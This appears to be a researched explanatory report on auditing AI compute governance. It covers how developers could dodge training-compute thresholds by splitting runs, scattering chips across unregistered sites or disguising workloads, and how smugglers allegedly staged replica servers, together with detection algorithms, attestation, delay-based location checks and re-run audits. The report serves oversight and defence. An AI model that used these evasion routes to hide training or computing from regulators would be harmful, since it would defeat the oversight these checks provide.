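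Providers don't normally see the customer's code, data or training settings, since collecting them would violate the customer's privacy. They can tell that 5,000 chips ran for a month, but they can't directly tell whether the chips trained a language model or simulated the weather. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that it would take two to four years to build chips and servers that could confirm such details without exposing them.

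The chips and hours booked also give only an upper limit on the operations performed, 2.5 times the true figure at 40% utilisation.

A developer could split a run into successive jobs, each starting from the weights the previous one produced, and spread them over several accounts or providers. It could also run the jobs side by side, each training a copy of the model on its share of the data. Or it could make training look like other work, such as answering users' questions or forecasting the climate. Seferis and Fist consider successive jobs the easiest method, because the technical work hardly changes.

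### Classifying a single job

Their first algorithm sorts each job into "training", "potentially training" or "non-training". The provider asks the customer what the job is for and accepts the answer if it is "training". Otherwise, the provider compares three measurements with set limits: total operations, throughput (operations per second) and bandwidth (the speed of the links between machines). A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, and one that reaches one or two counts as potentially training.

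For a law that applies at 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit on total operations at 10²⁴, so every part of a run split into as many as 100 equal parts would still be flagged. Smaller parts may still reach the bandwidth limit, because chips that train a large model together exchange so much data that data centres connect them with specialised links.

The test also flags a lot of innocent work. Five hundred H100s at peak speed perform 10²⁴ operations in just over three weeks, so it would soon flag a company that runs a chatbot on 500 of them. Seferis and Fist accept this because they would rather have some unnecessary inspections than miss a dangerous run.

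A developer can't easily evade the test by disguising a training run, because a disguise can only add activity. Fake internet traffic can make training resemble a chatbot service, but the training still needs the same operations, in the same time, over links of the same speed, so a job that was above the limits stays above them. This argument doesn't cover changes to the training method itself, which can reduce the bandwidth training needs.

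### Adding jobs together

The second algorithm takes all of one customer's flagged jobs and examines every period between the start of the earliest and the end of the last. For each period, it does the following:

1. It finds jobs that ran one after another, adds up their operations, and divides the sum by the time they took together.
2. It finds jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and makes the same calculations for them.
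3. It repeats the calculations for combinations of successive and parallel jobs.

If any sum reaches the legal threshold, or any combined throughput reaches its limit, the algorithm flags the customer for inspection. The limit on exchanged data depends on the size of a frontier model and the number of updates its training requires. Seferis and Fist would lower this limit by a few orders of magnitude as a safety margin.

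If a developer splits a run of 10²⁶ operations into 25 successive jobs of 4 × 10²⁴, each job is below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but the first algorithm flags all 25 because each exceeds 10²⁴. The second algorithm adds up the jobs and reaches 10²⁶. With 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, each job would take about 12 days and the whole run just under ten months. A check on the total alone might not catch the run until its last day, so the throughput limit is needed to catch it earlier.

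### From a throughput limit to a number of chips

The throughput limit is meant to make secret training too slow to be worthwhile. Seferis and Fist assume that developers want to finish within about 18 months, and that a run lasting three to four years would produce a model that others had long overtaken. Taking 3.5 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds, gives:

throughput limit = 10²⁶ operations ÷ 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

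The limit corresponds to about 914 H100s at peak speed, or about 2,300 at 40% utilisation. The developer with 10,000 chips would exceed it on the first day.

Many legitimate customers would also exceed the limit of 914 H100s. Seferis and Fist expect false alarms to impose little burden because only a few companies can finance frontier training, but 914 H100s cost only about $23 million at $25,000 each. The same calculation gives a limit of about 91 chips for the EU's threshold, so the check would be impractical there without another way to rule out ordinary customers. Basing the limit on 18 months instead of 3.5 years would raise it to about 2,100 chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Runs longer than 18 months could then pass the throughput check, though the sum would still catch them when they reached the threshold.

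### What the method takes for granted

Seferis and Fist argue from assumptions and report no field trial. They note that public datasets of cloud workloads don't represent frontier training. Nobody therefore knows how often the method would flag an honest customer or miss a split run. Three of its assumptions need particular scrutiny.

Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training, but a split run doesn't need a provider that can host all of it. Each of the 25 jobs in the split run would take 1,000 H100s about four months, and more companies can supply 1,000 chips than 10,000. Seferis and Fist say the exact number of providers doesn't matter, but that is true only if all of them take part.

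The method also assumes that providers know which accounts belong together. A company that rents through subsidiaries or a reseller appears as several customers, each with a smaller total. Billing records show who pays, but they may not show who owns the customer or who uses the chips.

Finally, someone has to combine the providers' records. If five providers each hosted five of the 25 jobs, each would see only 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the total. Seferis and Fist propose that providers report large jobs to one another or to a regulator, using customer identifiers instead of legal names. Each customer's identifier would have to be the same at every provider. Such reporting is only partly in place. They think the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would need a common procedure.

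An auditor reviewing a developer can still add up its rented computing by hand, using invoices held by the developer and its affiliates. The auditor can ask each provider to confirm the chip-hours directly. If the developer left out a provider, the auditor may find it in the developer's bank payments.

### Training with little communication between sites

The check on parallel jobs works only if the jobs exchange enough data to notice. In ordinary training, each machine calculates an update from its share of the training data, and the machines average their updates after every step. For a model with 160 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one full update is 320 gigabytes. Sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection would take about seven hours.

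DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Compressing each exchange 150-fold shrinks the 320 gigabytes to about two, which the same connection can send in under three minutes.

Seferis and Fist knew of early experiments that cut communication about 500-fold. They expected their check to work anyway, because the remaining traffic would still be large for a frontier model and would recur at regular intervals. The experiments had also used only four servers with eight chips each, and models of up to a billion parameters. Seferis and Fist conceded that the check would fail if the sites needed almost no communication, for example if a developer could train the separate "experts" of a mixture-of-experts model independently and join them at the end.

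The argument from scale is weaker now. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters trained over the internet using 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Its chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, and it matched the quality of Llama-2-70B, a conventionally trained model of similar size. A run of 10²⁶ operations would still be about 200 times larger.

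### How far scattered training could go

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a simulator to estimate what larger runs of this kind would cost. MIRI researchers have proposed an international agreement that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require the registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. To avoid notice, the simulated developer buys chips and divides them among sites small enough not to require registration. Each site has a 100-megabit connection, and the run may last about two years.

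The simulator multiplies the operations that the chips perform by an efficiency factor to get the amount of compute that would achieve the same training in a single cluster. Waiting longer between exchanges lowers the factor by about 2–10%, and compression lowers it by about 1%. The largest loss usually comes from averaging copies of the model that have drifted apart, which can reduce the factor to as little as 15%. The simulator makes a second adjustment when limited memory at each site forces the developer to train too small a model on too much data.

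| Single-cluster equivalent | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent after adjusting for model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman concludes that developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using only sites that fall below every proposed monitoring limit. But few would want to pay for this at the upper end, and Rahman acknowledges that the extra cost is unattractive at present. A developer would spend $3.8 billion on a model about as good as one trained efficiently with a fifth of the compute, to avoid a Californian law whose penalties reach $1 million. Evasion is more affordable at the EU's threshold, where scattering the chips costs about three times as much as using one cluster, or roughly $20 million extra.

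A scattered run would also cross a legal threshold sooner than the table suggests, because the laws count every operation performed, however inefficient the run. The run with 34 sites is about 37% efficient, so it performs about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to achieve the equivalent of 10²⁵. It would pass the EU's threshold after about nine months.

The estimates for larger runs are the least certain. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated by up to 300 times in model size and 250 times in the number of copies. More pessimistic assumptions about compression reduce the adjusted compute of one configuration with 2,000 sites by 49%. The simulations also assume that the developer has enough fresh training data and that all sites finish each round together.

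Rahman derived the two-year limit from how long a run could last before one started later, with better chips and methods, would overtake it. That would take about 740 days under the proposed agreement, which would slow progress, but only four and a half months at the current pace. Rahman writes that even six-month runs would exceed the thresholds by wide margins. However, the configurations in the table come close to their targets only after two years, so a six-month run would need several times as many chips.

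Rahman's results don't directly contradict those of Seferis and Fist, because Rahman's simulated developer owns its chips and no cloud provider is watching them. At 40 megabits per second, which Rahman gives as an upper bound for such training, a site would exchange up to about 320 terabytes in two years. A cloud provider could notice that much data leaving a job that should need no outside contact. But 40 megabits per second is below the average American household's upload speed of 57 megabits per second, and encryption hides the content, so Rahman rates monitoring by internet companies as having very little value.

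### Finding sites that no provider reports

The countermeasures that Rahman recommends mostly look for hardware, money and people. Their ratings are judgements and not the results of trials.

A registry of who owns which chips would be particularly useful because scattered training is inefficient and needs more chips, so there are more to account for. Rahman rates a registry that also verifies location as highly effective against companies and moderately effective against states. But many chips already in use lack the necessary features, and a developer could combine them with newer, registered ones.

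The registry's rules also need to cover memory. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips have about the same computing power as 16 H100s but three times the memory, so they can hold a much larger model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore extended the proposed registration rule to clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According to the paper, the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require the developer to use about five times as many sites. Rahman's later paper gives a similar estimate for sites but a smaller cost increase, roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ operations.

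Financial records are most useful for finding large runs. Rahman estimates that a run the size of Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would require $441 million of hardware, which a private company would struggle to hide. The $31 million run needs only 544 chips, which a large AI company could buy without attracting attention. An auditor inside the company could still find the chips by comparing purchases with the declared inventory.

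Whistleblowers become more likely as the number of sites grows, since each site needs people to install and maintain it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report violations 10–30% of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting chip export violations, and Rahman suggests a similar programme for unauthorised training. Such a programme would do little against a government, because other countries may be unable to protect government staff who report it. It may also be less effective against 34 sites than against thousands.

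Inspectors could visit suspected sites at short notice, as the United States and Russia did at each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. Evidence at one site may lead them to the others. But with newer training methods, a run can continue when a site drops out, so Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across the suspected network.

### What American rules require of cloud providers

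In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require cloud providers to identify customers who train large models. The rule was not final when Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* appeared that year. The essay warned that if identity checks applied only above a compute threshold, customers could avoid them by splitting their runs. An auditor should confirm the proposal's current status before assuming that the law requires a provider to keep records of customers' identities.

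Export controls now require more specific checks. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing capacity was not an export. This apparently allowed Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips to rent them abroad, and data centres in Southeast Asia grew to serve them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

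The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts this practice. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will give significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre starts such a service later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Data centres that already provided the service have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one.

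Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,840, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. Like the throughput limit derived above, it restricts the rate of computing, not the total. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations but about 13 months to perform 10²⁵.

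The rule adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. It is less clear whether this covers one customer's separate contracts with unrelated operators, none of whom would know how much the customer rents in total. The rule covers access through intermediaries. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it also applies when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a restricted company.

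Suppliers must ask data centres how they check their customers, including the customers' direct and indirect owners. If a data centre cannot or will not answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that companies may need information about their customers' customers that existing contracts don't entitle them to. Ownership records would help an auditor link accounts. But the rule targets restricted companies, so it offers little help with an American or European developer that splits a run among several providers.

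A company could relabel another kind of system to qualify for an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or content to users. Companies that use the exemption must report to BIS, and Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that it excludes systems with generative models. A provider that cannot see its customer's code may be unable to check whether the system includes one. The auditor should ask what the system produces and whether its use of chips is consistent with that.

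The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority to regulate such services. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported in mid-November that the Senate had not yet passed it. BIS still maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals, as National Law Review explains, so an auditor cannot assume that a rental contract signed before November 2026 was lawful.

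## Confirming that declared chips exist and where they are

The hardware-based estimate of training compute uses the number of chips, and the American rule on remote access uses the capacity of a data centre. Neither figure is reliable if the chips on the inventory don't exist or have left the country. Inspectors usually confirm an inventory by visiting the site and comparing the equipment's serial numbers with the list. American prosecutors allege that three men and their associates staged thousands of fake servers to get past that check.

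### The replica servers

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men linked to Supermicro, a Californian maker of AI servers: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, all three were charged with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Sun has since pleaded guilty, but the charges against Liaw and Chang remain unproven.

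Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company they call "Company-1" bought about $2.5 billion of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 while posing as the end user. The servers went to Company-1 through Taiwan. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China without the required licence. Between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, at least $510 million of servers allegedly took this route.

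The manufacturer's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew. The indictment, as summarised in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), alleges that the staff then put shipments on hold and began audits, but that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds. It alleges that Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data centre space for everything it was buying.

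The replicas allegedly stood in warehouses where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases. They didn't work, but they looked like the manufacturer's servers. The manufacturer audited one warehouse in August 2025, and the Commerce Department inspected Company-1's purchases that December. Some of the same replicas were on display both times. Before the December visit, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Sun then made false statements to the Commerce officer, according to the indictment.

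Surveillance cameras recorded the two men preparing the replicas, and the Justice Department published stills from the footage. Prosecutors also cite encrypted messages about how many servers to order, where in China to send them, and how to keep the compliance team and the authorities from finding out. The department did not say in its statement what first alerted investigators, and nothing in the statement suggests that an inspector recognised a replica on the spot.

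Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Government, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026), and a trial is due in 2027. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiring to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reported that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027 and that Chang had not yet appeared in court.

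Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the men had deceived the company too. In August, Supermicro announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that any current senior manager had known of the alleged scheme. Several employees in sales, technical support and business development lost their jobs in connection with the investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*.

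### What a sample can find

Auditors rarely have time to examine every server, so they check a random sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of the items is false, and the test recognises a false item with probability *s*. One random check then finds a false item with probability *fs*, and *n* independent checks find at least one with probability:

1 − (1 − *fs*)ⁿ

If 5% of the servers are replicas and the test always recognises one, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. That number barely depends on the size of the inventory, so 59 checks are about as good for 50,000 servers as for 5,000. It depends heavily on the quality of the test, as the number of checks needed for a 95% chance shows:

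| Chance of recognising a false item | Half of items false | 5% false | 1% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 59 | 299 |
| 50% | 11 | 119 | 598 |
| 10% | 59 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 598 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

If the allegations are true, the real servers had already left and almost everything on display was fake. A test that could recognise a replica would have exposed the scheme at the first server. But if the labels are genuine or well copied, *s* is close to zero for an inspector who only reads them, so reading every label in the building would not have helped.

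The same doubt applies to any claim that rests on a count. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defending his dealings with Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. Huang said Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to the article. How much the count proves depends on whether the people counting could tell a working Nvidia chip from an imitation.

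A small sample can miss violations even if reviewers recognise every one they see. A committee that investigated Supermicro in 2024 reviewed 11 export transactions and saw no evidence that anyone there had tried to get around export controls, according to Fortune (2026). The company's disclosures about the review did not mention China, so the review may not have covered the relevant sales. Even a random sample of 11 would contain no improper transactions 57% of the time if 5% of a company's transactions were improper.

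The formula also overstates the chance that a weak test will find a replica, because it counts every check as an independent chance to recognise one. Replicas from the same workshop are likely to be alike, so a test that misses one will probably miss the rest. If a test has a 50% chance of being able to recognise that kind of replica, checking more servers can never raise the chance of finding one above 50%. A second, equally good test that fails for unrelated reasons would raise that limit to 75%. An auditor with a spare day should therefore add another kind of test before checking more servers.

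The auditor should draw the sample from the manufacturer's sales records, because a list supplied by the site may leave out servers that are no longer there. If the customer has several warehouses, the auditor should visit them at the same time or mark each item after examining it. Otherwise the customer can move the same objects between warehouses and present them as different servers at each visit.

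### Turning the servers on

The simplest improvement on reading labels is to try starting the servers, which exposes replicas that don't work, but this takes time and power. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts. A storage warehouse may not be able to power many of them at once, so the auditor may have to take the chosen boxes to a data centre. If each server takes 15 minutes, starting 59 of them one after another takes about 15 hours.

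Servers that contain their declared chips also sometimes fail to start. If 1% of them do, there is a 45% chance that at least one will fail in a sample of 59 such servers. A failure is therefore a reason to open the case and look for the declared chips, and only a missing or fake part is evidence of substitution.

A server that starts may still contain older or cheaper chips than the inventory claims. The auditor can read the model name and serial number that the software reports, but whoever controls the software can change them. Attestation gives stronger evidence. A chip that supports it holds a secret key, and the manufacturer certifies a matching public key that anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. The test has three steps:

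1. The auditor sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature with its identity.
3. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the identity with the sales record.

Because the number is new, the site cannot replay an earlier answer. A valid signature proves that a genuine chip with that identity is running and reachable at that moment, provided nobody has extracted its key. For chips that support it, attestation brings *s* close to 1 and requires little beyond powering the server.

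A chip's signed answer does not prove that the chip is in the room, because a machine on site could forward the auditor's question over a network to a chip elsewhere and pass back the answer. The auditor can prevent this by disconnecting the server from every outside network before the test. The signature also does not show what the chip was computing last month.

Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, can't attest many of the chips in service. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software works on three generations of chip but attests only the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Of the three chips named in the Supermicro-linked indictment, the B200 is a Blackwell chip, while the H100 and H200 are from the older Hopper generation. For older chips, the auditor can time a computation that a cheaper chip could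 not finish as quickly. This confirms the kind of chip, but not that it is the particular one on the inventory.

### Measuring distance by delay

A chip's location can be checked from far away because no signal travels faster than light. The auditor sends the random number from a computer at a known place, often called a landmark, and measures how long the signed answer takes to come back. The signal has to cover the distance twice, so:

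distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the auditor sends the question, the chip is at most 1,000 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Radio and satellite links can carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious auditor would allow for 1,500 km.

Whether that is precise enough depends on the place. The island of Hainan in southern China is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so an answer that reaches a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds rules out a chip in China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so the same result there would not rule out China. The auditor would need a round trip of about a millisecond, which requires a landmark very close to the data centre.

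A fast, signed answer is good evidence that a chip is where its owner declared it to be, because a distant chip cannot answer sooner than the signal can travel. A slow answer may have an innocent cause, since extra delay can make a nearby chip look distant. Suppose an honest chip is 600 km from the landmark, the cable route is one and a half times that distance, and the network equipment and signing add 3 milliseconds. The answer takes 12 milliseconds, so a limit of 10 milliseconds would raise a false alarm. Repeating the measurement helps if the delay comes from temporary congestion, but if it comes from a long cable route, the auditor needs a closer landmark.

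The signature matters as much as the timing, because any computer near the landmark could reply quickly. The landmarks must also be secure, because the result is only as reliable as the clock and location of the landmark that measured it.

Once the landmarks exist, the test costs little enough to run every day, and nobody has to travel. It can therefore detect a chip that is moved the week after an inspection. But a chip that does not respond may be in China, or it may be broken, switched off, or disconnected from the internet for security. A workable rule has to specify how long a chip may go without responding before someone goes to look for it. Even when a chip responds from the right place, a customer in another country may be renting it remotely.

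### Seals and surprise visits

Ordinary stickers come off with a little heat and stick again, as the alleged use of a hair dryer shows. A tamper-evident seal breaks or visibly changes when someone lifts it. Better versions contain a random pattern, such as scattered particles. The manufacturer photographs the pattern at the factory, and the inspector compares the photograph with the seal on site. A seal across the joint between a server's case and lid can show that the case is the one that left the factory and that nobody has opened it.

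Seals cost little per server, but inspectors need the reference photographs and the training to use them. Honest operators open servers to replace failed parts, so a broken seal is suspicious only if the repair log has no matching entry. Someone independent of the site must then reseal the server. Seals also don't help with servers that the manufacturer has already sold without them.

Surprise inspections also help, because staging thousands of replicas takes preparation. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticised a bill in Congress for listing "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that a site with advance warning can remove whatever it doesn't want inspectors to see. Advance warning also gives the site time to bring in replicas.

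An unannounced visit shows what was at the site that day. It requires a right of entry, which a manufacturer can put in its sales contract but an American official abroad may need the host government to grant. Its reliability also depends on how the inspector tests the chips. An inspector who only reads the labels will miss replicas that stay in the warehouse all year.

People with no stake in the sale hold some of the best evidence. At an assumed $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers, which would draw some 83 megawatts when running. A customer that claims to use them must have a data centre and an electricity supply of that size. The auditor can ask the landlord and the electricity company to confirm both, which would expose a false lease. If the customer claims the servers are in storage, the auditor should ask why the customer would leave idle such expensive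 equipment that is losing value.

Warehouse and shipping staff may know whether declared chips exist and where they are. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a whistleblower bill that would require a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence applies some of these methods at scale. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025, mainly as a tool for managing data centres. Customers install an open-source program on their servers that sends hardware data to Nvidia's cloud service. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had developed a way to estimate a chip's location from this data and from network delays, but that the company did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

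The software was voluntary at first. Nvidia then reportedly required it of cloud providers in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, which gives preferred access to its chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They must use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips during BIS inspections. Nvidia will also carry out physical checks after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

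Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. At $25,000 each, they would be worth about $2.5 billion, roughly what Company-1 allegedly spent on servers. Nvidia has not disclosed when the new requirement takes effect, what happens to a customer that ignores it, or exactly how it will verify location in an audit. There are no published figures on how often the software places a correctly declared chip in the wrong country or fails to detect that a chip has moved.

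A smuggler's customer in China has no reason to install the software, so the software will seldom report a chip from a forbidden place. It is mainly useful to an auditor for identifying missing chips. If Nvidia's records show that a provider bought 10,000 chips and only 7,000 have ever reported, the auditor knows which 3,000 to ask for. This works only for customers who are required to use the software. The requirement covers neoclouds but not, for example, a trading company that claims to be storing servers for later use.

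### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require something similar. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The bill would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

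Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation act. Congress has passed that act every year for more than half a century, so the bill is likely to become law, but it had not when she wrote.

The chip industry's main public objection has been that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise in private, though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him recalling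 their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

Nvidia's software has since weakened the objection, at least for customers who cooperate. Tracking chips whose owners want to hide them is harder and can still fairly be called "untested".

Another objection, which Nvidia made publicly in 2025, is that building secret access or a remote off-switch into chips would create a weakness for hackers to exploit and make customers stop trusting American products. This is a strong argument against an off-switch, but a location check only requires the chip to return a signed answer to a random number. It doesn't let anyone stop the chip or read its data. The check does add software that can contain flaws, but if that software is an open-source program that customers install themselves, outsiders can look for the flaws.

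Privacy is a more practical worry, because detailed hardware data can reveal how busy a company's chips are and when it is training a model. The location check needs only the chip's identity, the time, and an upper limit on the chip's distance from a landmark. Nvidia's program collects more because it is also a maintenance tool. A regulator could ask for the location result alone, and an independent body could run the landmarks so that neither Nvidia nor the government held the full record.

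The Act's effect would depend on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. According to Newsroom America, the options include inspections, signals from the chip, and company attestations, meaning written assurances rather than cryptographic signatures. Eastland describes the requirement in the final package as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". An inventory could satisfy that wording even if inspectors only read serial numbers, and the replicas were allegedly made to pass that check.

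The committee's version gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which it must do only "to the maximum extent practicable". If the final text keeps that deadline, the requirement may not apply until late 2027. It would cover chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so chips already installed abroad would apparently be exempt until they were re-exported or transferred. For those chips, an auditor still has to go to the site, pick servers from the manufacturer's list and turn them on.

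## Verifying what the chips computed

A genuine chip in its declared location can still do undeclared work. A data centre declared to be serving a chatbot may be training a model, and a training run may have used different data or starting weights from those in its records. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an inspector has to confirm both that the declared work took place as described and that the chips did nothing else.

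An auditor can test a declaration by repeating a sample of the declared work. Ruling out undeclared work is harder because there is no record of it to repeat from. Several studies in 2026 tried to do this by measuring power use.

### Fixing the records before choosing a sample

An auditor who repeats a piece of training needs to know that the developer didn't prepare that piece specially. Hash commitments give this assurance. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, 32 bytes long in one common version. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. If the developer hands over the fingerprint today and the file next month, the auditor can recompute the fingerprint to check whether the file has changed. Until it hands over the file, the developer has disclosed practically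 nothing about its weights.

A commitment shows only that a record is unchanged, and a record that was false in March is still false in June. The auditor therefore has to repeat some of the work as well. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, does this in four steps:

1. The developer divides the run into segments of a fixed number of training steps. For each segment it saves the starting weights, the internal state of the training program, a list of the data used, and the final weights.
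2. It hashes these records, then hashes the fingerprints in groups until one remains, and publishes that one. This structure is a Merkle tree.
3. The auditor picks segments using a random number that did not exist when the developer made the commitment.
4. For each segment, the auditor checks the records against the published fingerprint, loads the starting weights, repeats the steps on the recorded data, and compares the result with the recorded final weights.

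The tree lets the auditor check one segment without seeing the others. If the tree joins fingerprints in pairs, proving that one record belongs to a set of 1,024 requires ten other fingerprints.

Suppose the developer declares the run from the earlier example, which trained 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens using 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer divides the run into 1,000 segments but secretly used other data in 50 of them. By the sampling formula, re-running 59 random segments gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50, provided that a re-run always exposes a false segment. This takes 5.9% of the original compute, or about 17 days on 1,000 H100s.

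Shorter segments reduce the compute needed for the check. With 10,000 segments and the same 5% of the training falsified, checking 59 segments is still enough, but it takes only 0.59% of the training compute, or less than two days on the same chips. However, the developer has to store more checkpoints. At 12 bytes per parameter for the weights and the program's state, each checkpoint takes 2.4 terabytes, so 10,000 of them take 24 petabytes. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by having the developer commit after each epoch (one full pass through the data) and delete whatever the auditor didn't pick. Large language models may be trained on most of their data only once, so daily commitments would suit them better.

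A successful check supports the parameter and token counts behind the declared compute total. It also gives the auditor a sample of the training data, which may reveal text that another model wrote. The same method works for inference. The operator commits to the weights, the requests and the answers, and the auditor reruns a random sample of the requests and checks whether the declared model gives the recorded answers.

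### Why a re-run never matches exactly

Chips round after each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. A chip adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from one run to the next or between chip models and software versions. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can grow along a segment.

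Auditors therefore accept a result that is close enough:

distance between recorded and recomputed weights ≤ tolerance

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a training log as valid only if every recorded update meets this condition. The auditor has to set the tolerance before the check begins. It must be larger than the error that honest re-runs of a segment produce, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that it should also be far smaller than a reference distance. The verifier finds that distance by repeating the training with different random choices and measuring how far apart the finished models are. Nobody will repeat a frontier run for this purpose, so an auditor would have to estimate the distance from smaller models.

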